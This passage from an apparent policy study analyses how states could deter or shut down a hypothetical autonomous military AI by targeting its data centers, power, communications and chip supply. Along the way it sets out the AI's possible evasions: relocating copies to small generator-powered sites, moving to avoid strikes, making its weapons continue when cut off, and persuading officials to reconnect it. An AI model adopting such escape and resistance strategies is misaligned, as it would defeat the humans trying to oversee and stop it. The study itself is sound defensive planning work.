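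The strikes are even weaker evidence about military AI. American rules require cloud companies to keep government and military data in the United States or on American bases unless they have special permission, so the damaged sites may have held no such data. RUSI doubts that Iran knew whether they did. Cloud companies do not publish who their customers are or where each customer's work runs, and that work can move between regions. A state that wanted to threaten an AI would have the same difficulty locating it, and the AI could make this harder by moving whenever it suspected that the state had found it.

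Despite the threats, work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf generally continued, with some delays and much higher insurance costs, EnterpriseAM reports. The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) quotes an Oracle executive as saying that the company is adding sites in both countries but is reluctant to disclose where they all are. Its customers now ask about a "digital embassy", an arrangement that lets them move their systems to another country if they are threatened while keeping legal control of them. Companies are thus already developing the kind of arrangement that an AI could use to move itself out of danger.

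### Hardening and defense

The UAE has responded by reconsidering its plan to build the 5-gigawatt campus on a single 26-square-kilometer site. Four of the people who spoke to Reuters said it would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. They may put some buildings underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The new plan is not final, and G42 says work is progressing as planned.

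Spreading out the campus makes training less efficient, and building underground costs more. A buried hall protects the accelerators but still needs electricity, cooling and network links from outside. Air defenses can stop a small attack more easily than a large one. In the inequality given earlier, hardening lowers q, the chance of punishment. It also lets the AI keep more of its capacity during an attack, which weakens denial.

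Vogt and Kollars, in a Modern War Institute article, expect the largest campuses to become strategic assets that states must defend from sabotage, cyberattack and conventional strikes. Companies have proposed American campuses of 7 to 11 gigawatts, several times the size of any now running. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) likewise treats uninterrupted computing as a national security priority, because federal agencies increasingly rely on AI for decisions. Both are policy arguments, and neither is based on tests of how well a defended site would survive an attack.

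They also assume that the danger comes from a foreign enemy or a terrorist group. Defenses this strong would protect whatever ran in a state's data centers, including a system that the state later lost control of. Its officials could still enter the site and cut the power if they still controlled the doors, the guards and the air defenses. Other states would have fewer options than before for stopping the system. If the state had given an AI command of the defenses around the accelerators it ran on, the state itself would also have few options.

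Security against theft could have the opposite effect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special buildings for running models that foreign intelligence services would want to steal. These buildings would have few outside connections, fixed software, restricted physical access and data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. RAND recommends them for national security work and believes developers could build them with proven technology.

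The same barriers would make it harder for a model to copy itself out. If its weights had never left a few such buildings, destroying them would destroy the AI as well as its computing capacity, so the threat would be a much stronger deterrent. States would have to be sure that no other copy existed, including backups and earlier versions held by the developer.

A government that lost control of its own AI might not need to destroy the data center running it. If the site were on its territory, the government could send police or soldiers to seize it, and would keep the accelerators and the option of turning them back on. Vogt and Kollars suggest that China might similarly want to seize AI data centers in Taiwan intact during an invasion.

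## Electric power

Accelerators stop within a fraction of a second of losing electricity, so a power cut would affect an AI sooner than the loss of any other supply. On a small scale, though, power is one of the easiest supplies to replace, because anyone can buy a diesel generator. How much leverage states gain from cutting power depends mainly on how much electricity the AI needs at one site and what backup power the site has. The evidence comes from engineering guides, market data on power equipment, and three bombing campaigns against national grids, none of which was intended to stop a computing system.

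### How a data center is supplied

Most data centers draw their power from the public grid. If it fails, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) take over at once and carry the load until backup generators start. According to *Design considerations for the deployment of UPS systems in data centers* (2020), a guide from the UPS manufacturer Schneider Electric, an interruption of more than 20 milliseconds can crash the computers, and operators may need hours or days to restart everything after a 60-second interruption.

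Data center backup batteries last only minutes. *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center* gives a range from about one minute at the largest cloud sites to thirty minutes at some older ones. An engineer quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Batteries of the future* has seen operators cut runtime to five minutes over the past decade, and warns that aging can reduce that to three.

Backup generators run only as long as their fuel lasts. *How a UPS and backup generator work together to maintain uptime*, a guide from the generator maker Rehlko, gives a range of several hours to several weeks. *Diesel vs Gas Generator*, an undated comparison page, gives a runtime of 24 to 72 hours or more for diesel stored in on-site tanks. That figure is plausible but weakly supported, and a military site could store far more fuel.

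| Source of power | Role | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Normal supply at most sites | No buffer if it fails |
| Batteries | Bridge to the generators | About 1 to 30 minutes |
| Diesel generators | Backup | About 1 to 3 days on stored fuel, longer with deliveries |
| On-site gas plant | Main supply at some new sites | No limit while gas arrives, no buffer if it stops and the site has no stored fuel |

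These times assume that the data center keeps running at full load. An AI with enough diesel for 48 hours at full load could run for roughly eight days if it cut its power use to a quarter. It could then complete a week-long plan on stored fuel, if a quarter of the machines were enough to carry it out.

A government can threaten to switch off the grid supply to a site on its own territory, and can restore it the same day if the AI complies. Backup generators weaken the threat because they would let the AI keep working, and perhaps retaliate, before it lost any capacity.

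### Power plants at the data center

In December 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centers, wrote that every major AI cluster except xAI's ran on grid power. Developers have since turned to "behind-the-meter" generation, or power plants on the customer's side of the electricity meter, mostly to get power sooner. Thomas reports in *Bypassing the Grid* that a new grid connection can take up to seven years in the busiest part of Virginia, while xAI had its first Memphis cluster running on mobile gas generators about four months after work began.

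Thomas heads Cleanview, a company that tracks these projects through permits, company filings and satellite images. In mid-2026 he found about 2 gigawatts (GW) operating out of roughly 90 GW planned. By October Cleanview counted 4.9 GW operating, 15.8 GW under construction and more than 115 GW planned, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts the capacity of all the world's data centers at 120 GW. The on-site gas plants operating in the United States therefore equal only about 4 percent of that total, though their share of the largest AI sites is higher.

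Many of the planned plants may never be built. BloombergNEF, an energy research group, counts 181 GW of proposed gas plants alongside data centers worldwide, but this is not a forecast of construction (EconoTimes, *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers*, 2026). Binding equipment orders are better evidence, and Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros count 75 GW of them for AI sites in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (2026). SemiAnalysis forecast in June 2026 that on-site plants would power well over half of new American data centers from 2028.

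An on-site plant does not always make a data center independent of the grid. Holbrook and colleagues describe a 1,000 MW data center with a 1,200 MW on-site plant and permission to import only 250 MW from the grid. The data center can keep running if the grid fails, but if the plant fails, it must find other power or shed 750 MW of load. With a full-sized grid connection, it could keep running after losing either source, so states would have to cut both to shut it down. A site with no grid connection depends on a gas supplier instead of the utility.

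Sites without a grid connection also lose power more often. Some plan for 99 or 99.9 percent uptime, which allows about 88 or 9 hours without power each year, and expect a later grid connection to cut that downtime tenfold. Batteries at these sites cover outages and smooth out the load from AI training, which can swing fast enough to wear out turbine shafts. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries at its first Memphis site after it had trouble matching its turbines to the accelerators.

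Reactors would give a much longer buffer, because a large one usually runs for 18 to 24 months between refuelings, but few will be available soon. Google's agreement with the reactor developer Kairos Power aims for a first unit around 2030, and the reactor at Three Mile Island that Microsoft has contracted to restart will feed the public grid. Solar panels and batteries need no fuel deliveries, but a site that runs on them alone needs extra equipment to keep its voltage stable and to detect short circuits. Holbrook and colleagues mention that one developer, Crusoe, is trying this without a grid connection.

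### Fuel, parts and crews

A gas plant needs a pipeline, and a nearby pipeline may have no spare capacity. Holbrook and colleagues give an example of 150 million cubic feet of gas a day running about 750 MW of engines. At that rate, a 1 GW campus needs 200 million cubic feet a day. Operators can protect themselves against a loss of supply with a second pipeline, stored liquefied gas or engines that also burn another fuel. Companies also truck in compressed gas while they wait for a pipeline, which is far more practical for a small plant than for a large one.

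Withholding spare parts would take much longer to work. One Caterpillar engine needs its first large service after 20,000 hours and a major overhaul after 80,000. At 8,000 running hours a year, the service would come after two and a half years and the overhaul after ten. An AI whose plan would take months could put off the work on a new engine and accept a few breakdowns.

Large fleets of gas engines need constant maintenance. Texas has permitted 620 gas engines with 2,582 MW of capacity for an OpenAI campus, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. If each engine needed its first large service after two and a half years, crews would service about five engines a week on average. An AI without robots that could do this work would keep needing human mechanics. Those mechanics could refuse, or their government could order them to leave.

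Engine suppliers have less leverage because they compete. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. In Mohseni's model of identical suppliers, none could gain much by threatening to withhold an engine. Switching makers is harder for parts of an installed engine, and turbine blades come from only a few specialized foundries. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* reports that some blades take 60 to 90 weeks to make.

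### Waiting for turbines and transformers

A strike on a power plant would matter for longer if the AI could not quickly replace the equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that average delivery times for turbines in the United States have reached six years, and that orders exceed 100 GW while manufacturing capacity is 60 to 70 GW. Holbrook and colleagues likewise find that the first open production slots are after 2030.

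A buyer with enough money can avoid much of this wait. Anthropic paid $3.4 billion to take over another company's orders for 1.7 GW of generators. Buyers also resell delivery slots for turbines, in one case for 46 percent more than the original price once all costs are included. Piston engines are easier to get than turbines, and some companies rent out generators on trailers. A state-backed AI might requisition machines instead of buying them.

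Large transformers are harder to improvise. They change the voltage between the transmission lines and the site, and manufacturers build many of them to order. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put average American lead times at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. A gigawatt campus that lost its main transformers and had no spares could therefore lose its grid supply for more than two years. That estimate is based on peacetime lead times, and a government at war could take spares from other sites or get them from allies.

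### Iraq, Serbia and Ukraine

The United States and its allies attacked Iraq's power system from the first night of the 1991 Gulf War. They used only a few hundred of the war's tens of thousands of air strikes on it, and Iraq lost the use of roughly nine-tenths of its generating capacity. Harvard researchers who visited that spring estimated that output had recovered to about a fifth of its prewar level by May. Iraqi engineers restored much of the rest over the next year or two, partly by stripping damaged plants for parts.

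In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi forces had generators for their command posts and air defenses, and they kept firing missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia until the last days of the war. Iraq began to leave Kuwait only after a ground offensive started, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power. Thomas Griffith, an American air force officer, reviewed this and earlier campaigns in *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994). He concluded that attacks on electrical systems make sense mainly in a long war against a country that must produce its own weapons, because armed forces use a small part of a nation's electricity and have backup power.

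NATO first attacked Serbia's grid in the sixth week of its 1999 air campaign. The first raid, in early May, cut power to about 70 percent of the country but did little lasting damage, and repair crews restored most of the supply within about a day. NATO's spokesman said the alliance now had its finger on Yugoslavia's light switch. Later raids that month did more damage. The Yugoslav army in Kosovo had its own generators and fuel, and most of the force survived the campaign.

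President Slobodan Milošević accepted NATO's terms on June 3. Stephen Hosmer, in the RAND study *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (2001), attributed this largely to infrastructure damage and the fear of much worse to come. Other accounts give more weight to Russia's withdrawal of diplomatic support and the possibility of a ground invasion. Because these pressures coincided, the effect of the power cuts cannot be isolated. Kosovo is still the best of the three examples of deterrence by punishment, because the expectation of further losses probably influenced Milošević's decision.

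Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power grid has lasted far longer. It began in October 2022, and by September 2024 the IEA estimated that Ukraine had lost about two-thirds of its prewar generating capacity to destruction, damage or occupation. Ukrainian crews repaired the grid well enough to end the first winter's scheduled blackouts in February 2023 and resume electricity exports that April, but new waves of attacks followed. Ukraine also imported electricity from the European grid, received donated transformers from abroad and built smaller generators at many sites. In January 2026, after more strikes during severe cold, the government declared an energy emergency.

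Military production nevertheless grew. Ukraine reported making more than 2 million drones in 2024, many of them in small workshops that could run on generators. By the end of the winter of 2025–26, its government had not accepted Russia's terms, so the campaign had not achieved its apparent political aim.

In these campaigns, crews restored lightly damaged equipment within days, but destroyed power stations took much longer to replace. Outside help made a large difference, and an AI at war with humans in general might get none.

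How armed forces kept working through power cuts is a weaker guide to how an AI would fare, because command posts and drone workshops need little electricity. A gigawatt data center campus uses more electricity than a hundred large factories drawing 5 MW each, and a few truckloads of diesel can't keep most of its machines running. It is more like the heavy industry that governments shut down to keep other users supplied.

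### Who is served first when power is short

Governments that ration electricity usually protect military sites, hospitals and telecommunications before other users, and send them the available diesel. An AI running on a military network could benefit from these rules even after its state had lost control of it, because grid operators might still treat its data centers as essential to defense.

Commercial data centers can also afford to outbid most other customers for power. Thomas estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, or more than $1 per kilowatt-hour. Holbrook and colleagues put revenue from running the best models as high as $100 billion per gigawatt, or about $11 per kilowatt-hour. American households pay less than 20 cents on average. The two estimates differ mainly because Thomas counts what developers charge to rent out the machines, while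 Holbrook and colleagues count what AI companies charge their users. With either level of revenue, a data center could pay emergency prices for power or fuel.

Peacetime rules in Texas do not always put large computing loads first. A law passed in 2025 lets the grid operator disconnect users of more than 75 MW when the grid is under stress. Holbrook and colleagues describe two arrangements in which data centers share a site with existing power plants. Within 30 minutes of an order, the data centers must cut their use or switch to backup so that the plants can send their full output to the public. A government could write similar rules for emergencies involving AI, though a 75 MW threshold would miss a site that uses a few tens of megawatts.

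### A gigawatt campus and a small site

A thousand copies of an AI need about 24 MW, according to the footprint estimate in the section on data centers. The figures below compare a site of that size with a 1 GW campus. The assumed values are a quarter of a liter of diesel per kilowatt-hour generated, 30,000 liters per road tanker, and about 4.2 MW per gas engine, as at the OpenAI campus in Texas.

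| | 24 MW site | 1,000 MW campus |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the AI | 1,000 | About 42,000 |
| Diesel per day | 144,000 liters, or 5 tankers | 6 million liters, or 200 tankers |
| Gas engines needed, without spares | 6 | About 240 |
| Natural gas per day | About 5 million cubic feet | About 200 million cubic feet |

A campus that size could not run on trucked diesel for long, and few places could supply it if its main source failed. States could threaten to refuse it a grid connection, stop its gas or destroy its power plant. They would also know where the plant was, because plants this large need permits and show up on satellite images. Even a foreign state with influence over the local utility might be able to act without a strike. Collins and Bronk (2025), in *AI Geoeconomics*, warn that China-linked entities may be able to influence power grids and 147 power plants in Southeast Asia,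 though Collins and Bronk are concerned with Chinese pressure on other states.

If its grid connection were cut, the 24 MW site would switch to its stored fuel. Five tankers of fuel a day could keep it running, and it would need six or seven engines, few enough to buy secondhand or take from a factory. To cut off its power, states would have to find the site and either destroy its generators or block its fuel deliveries. States that could destroy the generators could probably also destroy the accelerators, which would be harder to replace.

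An AI that needed 100,000 copies running at once would fill more than two campuses of one gigawatt each, and losing power at even one could stop its plan within minutes or days. If it needed only 1,000 copies, it could move them to a site with its own generators before it acted. A threat to the large campuses could then deter it only as punishment, because cutting their power would not stop the plan.

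## Communications

An AI with working generators can still lose contact with its weapons, its other data centers or the companies that sell it fuel. States could threaten to cut these links as a milder alternative to bombing, because cutting a link doesn't have to destroy anything the AI owns. How much the AI loses depends on what the link carries.

The evidence comes from engineering studies of AI training, records of damage to submarine cables, and the war in Ukraine, where each army lost some of its satellite service in 2026. Humans commanded both armies, so the war is better evidence about satellite links than about how an AI would react to losing them.

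### Three kinds of link

Links between data centers let separate sites act as one system. They carry training updates, backups and messages between copies of the AI. A site that loses these links can still run its own copies, but it can't train a model jointly with other sites or adjust a common plan as events change.

Communications links carry video and position reports from weapons and sensors to the AI, and carry its orders back to them. Without these links, the AI has to plan from old information and can't redirect a weapon it has already sent.

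The AI also needs to reach the people and firms that it buys from or tries to persuade. Without this contact, it couldn't order diesel, pay mechanics or win over officials, though it might not run short of anything until its stocks ran low. Direct evidence is lacking, but a loose parallel is Russian forces' acquisition of terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. The Insider's *No connection* describes unofficial imports and accounts in the names of front people in third countries. An AI could use intermediaries in the same way. An order for fuel is only a few kilobytes of text, so almost any connection could carry it. A government might therefore find it easier to freeze the AI's payments than to cut it off from every seller.

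| Link | What it has to carry | What the AI loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Between data centers, for training | Updates to a whole model every few seconds | Joint training, at once |
| Between data centers, for planning | Text messages and records | A common plan, as events change |
| To weapons and sensors | Video, positions and orders, with little delay | Current information and control in flight |
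| To suppliers and the public | Small amounts of text, with no hurry | Supplies and human help, over weeks or months |

### Bandwidth and delay

Training needs far more bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, than anything else on the list. It is also sensitive to delay. Ordinary large-scale training assumes delays of less than ten microseconds between accelerators, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on decentralized training. A signal in fiber takes about five microseconds per kilometer, so two kilometers of cable would reach that limit.

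Developers limit the effect of network delay by keeping the most delay-sensitive traffic local. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a cluster in which signals take 30 times as long to travel between buildings as within a rack. Each full copy of the model stays inside one building, and the buildings exchange only the updates that keep the copies identical, because those updates tolerate delay better than the traffic within a copy.

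Data centers that train an AI model together have to exchange very large updates. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run for a model with 72 trillion parameters, spread across 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. The sites exchange updates after about every five seconds of computing. The delay along the network is only 24 milliseconds, but each exchange has to finish within a quarter of a second, which requires a connection of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second. An ordinary 10-gigabit business line would need about 32 hours for one exchange, and more than 6,000 years for the 1.8 million exchanges in the full run.

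Engineers disagree about whether a dedicated network between data centers is practical. Epoch AI puts the cost at $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. *GeoPipe* (2025), which tested training on 64 processors at three sites, calls dedicated networks impractical and assumes shared lines of limited bandwidth. The disagreement may partly reflect different budgets. In either case, an AI that trained across several sites would train more slowly if it had to switch to the public internet.

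Messages between copies of an AI need much less bandwidth than training does. If a thousand copies each sent 1,000 words every second, at six bytes a word, they would use 48 megabits per second. Epoch AI gives about 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. A planning system could therefore keep working over connections too slow for training.

Direct control of weapons falls somewhere in between. If each video feed used 5 megabits per second, a thousand drones would send 5 gigabits per second. Delay matters more here, because a drone flying at 320 kilometers per hour covers almost 90 meters in a second. If the picture reached a distant AI one second late, the AI would be steering from the drone's old position. A weapon with an onboard model avoids this by using its own camera for the final approach.

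### Both armies lose satellite service

By early 2026 Russian units were using Starlink to share live video and steer drones far behind the front. In the first days of February SpaceX, at Ukraine's request, blocked all terminals in Ukraine except those of registered users. A Ukrainian operator quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Tak rosyjscy żołnierze narzekali na wyłączenie Starlinków* saw Russian artillery fire and drone attacks fall sharply the same day. Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometers in less than a week. Another operator guessed in an interview with The Star (2026) that Russia had lost half its capacity to attack.

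Most of these accounts come from the Ukrainian side. Intercepted Russian complaints also appear to mention trouble with the messaging app Telegram, so the loss of Starlink may not explain the whole decline.

Russia began replacing Starlink within days of losing access. On February 9 an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister reported mass deliveries of Russian satellite terminals to the front, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. A week later Ukrainian military intelligence claimed that the replacements did not work (RBC-Ukraine, *Russian forces' Starlink alternative fails*, 2026). Ukrainian soldiers give an account between these two in *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline*, describing the Russian terminals as slow and hard to hide. Russian shelling had increased again by mid-February, but mostly against positions that Russia had mapped long before.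 An AI without its sensors might likewise keep hitting fixed targets while losing track of moving ones.

Ukraine also had trouble that autumn with Starshield, the military version of Starlink. Drone units began losing their connections on the night of October 14 and later learned that terminals lost their signal above 160 kilometers per hour. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026) reports that the restrictions lasted a week and that Ukraine lost drones worth millions of dollars. The speed limit returned on November 10, and by the end of the month it applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to a military source in the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*.

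Who made the decision is disputed. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* reports that SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, ordered the October limits. Cook's *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026) reports that Musk denied responsibility and SpaceX blamed a technical problem.

The slower drones were easier to shoot down, and interceptors could rarely catch Russia's jet-powered drones. Mint describes flaws in every substitute. Cellular networks cover only some areas and are easier to jam, relays between drones delay the video, and an Israeli satellite service needs specialists on hand. Many drones would also have to go back to the manufacturer for refitting.

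Starshield is close to being a chokepoint, and its supplier, SpaceX, could tighten or relax limits on service by location and speed. States could threaten an AI's satellite links in the same graded way if they could tell which terminals it used. SpaceX could single out the Russian terminals only because Ukraine had registered its own. An AI inside an army would use registered terminals, so its state might have to disconnect its own troops to cut off the AI.

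### Weapons that continue without a link

Jamming has pushed Russia and Ukraine toward weapons that need less contact with an operator. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine learning still generally needed some communication and an operator to identify targets. That month Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones smuggled close to the bases in trucks. Ukraine claims that when some drones lost their signal, AI kept them on their planned routes and their warheads armed automatically on detecting a target, as UNIAN reports in *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*.

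Many Ukrainian drones now have "target lock", which lets them follow a target the operator has marked on the video even if jamming then breaks the connection. Russia's V2U drone goes further. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, judges it likely to be fully autonomous, because Ukrainian engineers found no parts for operator control in captured ones. V2Us choose their own targets and appear to coordinate by visual markings, which radio jamming can't block.

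Satellite navigation is also becoming less essential. Russia's long-range Geran drones can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*).

If states cut an autonomous military AI's communication links, they would do more to stop a campaign that the AI had to revise every day than to stop attacks it had already ordered. Weapons in flight could finish their attacks, and so could any others that the AI had loaded with orders in advance. The models onboard such weapons can recognize a target and steer toward it, but they can't plan a campaign. They also still make elementary mistakes. A developer told CEPA, a Washington research center, that trees confuse them and that they sometimes mistake glinting puddles for vehicles.

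### Cables, satellites and private fiber

The world has around 500 submarine cable systems, totaling more than 1.7 million kilometers (Ritmico, 2026, *Global partners advance plans to harden submarine cable networks*). They carry 95 to 99 percent of intercontinental internet traffic. War on the Rocks' *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* reports 150 to 200 cable faults a year and about 22 ships equipped to fix them, or roughly seven to nine repairs per ship a year.

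A single cable break often has little effect because operators reroute the traffic. When a West African cable failed on October 29, 2026, Congo Telecom switched to backup links and reported no disruption, according to the Nigerian Tribune's *WACS Submarine Cable repairs enter critical phase*. Several breaks close together are more serious. Five of Vietnam's international cables failed within a short time in early 2023, and repairs took nine months to fully restore service. Tonga, a remote island country, was cut off for five weeks after an underwater landslide in 2022.

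The average response time for cable repairs rose from less than 20 days in 2012 to more than 50 in 2024, mainly because of permits, according to an international advisory report that TechCentral covers in *The lone ship guarding Africa's internet*. War adds further delays, since crews may refuse to sail and insurers may cancel cover. War on the Rocks notes that a country that controls repair ships could also refuse to send them. Humans could likewise refuse to repair a cable that an AI relied on, since the AI would need ships and crews to restore it, but everyone else who relied on the cable would suffer too.

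Satellites have less capacity than cables but enough for orders, purchases and some video. Starlink is the dominant network, though rivals are growing. In November 2026, Eutelsat was preparing to launch 32 satellites to renew its OneWeb network, and Amazon was preparing to launch 40 for its Leo service, according to SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026).

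Large technology companies are also building their own undersea cables. Meta plans one more than 50,000 kilometers long. The war with Iran has stopped work on part of another Meta project in the Persian Gulf, as Thubron reports in *Meta's massive undersea cable project delayed in Persian Gulf*. A private cable gives its owner more control, but the owner's government could still order it switched off.

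All these alternatives protect the AI's small messages better than its training traffic. One large transatlantic cable carries 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of what each connection in Epoch AI's training network would need. Weapons orders could move to radio or a closed military network, so even shutting down the global internet, as some proposals envisage, might not stop them.

### When isolation backfires

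States might prevent an attack by cutting off the AI's communications before it gives its orders, but doing so afterward might only make the attack harder to call off. A weapon without a link can't receive a change of plan from the AI or from anyone else. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert warns that a drone flying 200 kilometers on its own could make an error and endanger civilians or its own side. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* attributes an explosion in a Romanian port to a Ukrainian naval drone that electronic warfare had pushed off course.

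After losing contact, a weapon might return to base, wait or carry on with its last task, depending on its software. An AI that controlled the software would make that choice, and if it expected to be isolated, it would have a reason to make its weapons carry on. Threatening to cut the AI's links could therefore make its weapons more dangerous.

Isolation also interferes with deterrence, because the AI can't respond to a threat it never receives. Even if it receives the threat and agrees to stop, it may be unable to recall distant weapons or notify its other data centers. Copies at different sites might continue with the last shared plan without knowing whether the others were still fighting, and humans would have to contact each site separately.

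The AI might also interpret the loss of its links as the start of an attack. In the earlier example, acting was worth 50 to the AI and holding back was worth 40. If cutting the links lowered its chance of success from 0.7 to 0.55, acting would be worth only 35 and the AI would hold back. But if the AI now expected strikes whatever it did, and this lowered the value of holding back to 30, it would act. An offer of safety could raise that value again, but only if the AI could receive and believe it.

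An isolated AI might receive a stand-down order and not believe it, since forging one would be an obvious way to defeat it. The Japanese soldier Hiroo Onoda had similar suspicions. He fought on in the Philippines until 1974 because he took leaflets about the end of the Second World War for enemy tricks, and he surrendered only when his former commander came in person to relieve him of duty. States would need to agree on a way to verify stand-down orders before they cut any communications links.

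Governments cutting off an autonomous military AI could leave a narrow channel open. A line of one kilobit per second carries about 20 words a second, enough to negotiate but far too little for training or live video. Limits on ordinary Starlink terminals in Ukraine similarly stopped fast drones from using the service but let troops in fixed positions keep talking. Even a few words could order an attack, however, so the line would have to end at a government office with no onward connection. Officials there could pass on threats and offers, but the AI could try to persuade them to reconnect it.

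## Chip plants and robot factories

An autonomous military AI would need chip plants and robot factories to replace lost machines and to grow. If states destroyed all of these plants, no copy of the AI would stop immediately, and it could keep running for years because accelerators wear out slowly. But its stock of machines could only shrink. The threat is therefore most likely to deter an AI that plans years ahead. Threatening attack drone factories could also deter an AI with a shorter planning horizon, because an army at war can use up its drones in weeks.

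The evidence comes from market estimates, failure records from working computer clusters and, for robots, a debate between two writers. Nobody has cut a large AI system off from all new hardware, so estimates of how long one would last are calculations.

### From design to finished chip

One company designs an accelerator's processor, and another prints it on silicon wafers in a fabrication plant, or fab, using lithography machines that project the pattern with light. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that feed the processor data. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory into one unit.

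Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes a supply chain in which one or a few companies dominate most stages. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia had about half of all units sold by late 2025, and over 66 percent of computing capacity |
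| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | One maker |
| Fabrication | TSMC (mainly Taiwan) | Nearly all leading-edge AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Three makers |
| Packaging | TSMC | One main supplier for the large American designers |

TSMC's share of the whole contract chipmaking market is lower, because that market includes older kinds of chips. The research firm TrendForce estimates that TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. TSMC earned about $40.2 billion that quarter, and Samsung, in second place, earned $3.26 billion, according to DRAMeXchange. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have 44 percent of the market in 2026 under a wider definition that includes companies making their own chips.

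TSMC has technological rivals. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both released products made with 2-nanometer processes, the newest generation, before TSMC did. But those products were a laptop processor and a phone processor, and Tom's Hardware finds no other contract manufacturer with competitive volume at TSMC's most advanced processes. If TSMC stopped, its rivals would know how to make similar chips but lack the plants to make enough of them.

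### Who could stop production

The stages run in series, so stopping any one of them stops the supply of new accelerators. A government with authority over TSMC or ASML could stop one stage alone, but stopping the memory stage would require South Korea and the United States to act together.

Stopping memory deliveries would also take effect sooner than banning new EUV machines. Accelerator output would fall as soon as memory stocks ran out. Fabs that already have EUV machines could keep using them as long as they had parts and people to service them, so a ban on new machines would mostly limit how many fabs could open in later years.

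The supply of processor wafers has more slack than the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four largest American AI chip designers used nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, but only about 11 percent of leading-edge processor wafers. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment took most of the other wafers. If half of that wafer capacity were lost, making the same number of accelerators would take about 22 percent of what remained, and the designers could probably outbid the phone companies for it. This slack is likely to shrink, because the next AI chips will use newer processes with tighter capacity. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

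China has a partly separate chip supply chain, developed after American export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC. Huawei's chips made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a November 2026 list of findings, puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch expected for July, the Huawei site has about 77,000. At 16 accelerators per copy, it could run nearly 5,000 copies of the AI in the earlier example. A coalition without China could therefore stop most chip production and still leave enough computing capacity for an AI of moderate size.

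### Why companies replace accelerators early

Companies usually replace accelerators because newer ones earn more. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis in which an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year and was losing more than $4,400 a year by its fourth, although it could physically run much longer. Data centers are short of power, and a new chip does more work with the same electricity. The pattern is similar in training, where Epoch finds a median of 3.9 years between an AI chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

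Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* reports a dispute over these economic lifetimes, with critics of the industry arguing for two or three years and Nvidia for four to six. Neither estimate applies well to an AI under embargo, because if the plants stopped, there would be no newer chips to make the old ones obsolete, and a military AI would not need its accelerators to earn a profit.

The physical lifetimes of AI chips are harder to establish. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Goedecke traces the widely repeated claim that they last "three years at most" to an anonymous source quoted in a social media post. He cites Google's claim that it has eight-year-old accelerators in full use, and a February 2026 statement by the head of AWS that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip from 2020. Both companies have an interest in making their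 equipment look durable, though their claims are specific.

### Measured failure rates

The accelerator failure rate that commentators quote most often, 9 percent a year, comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024), which reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. That is about 17 interruptions a year per 100 accelerators. A faulty accelerator or its memory caused roughly half of them, which gives the 9 percent rate.

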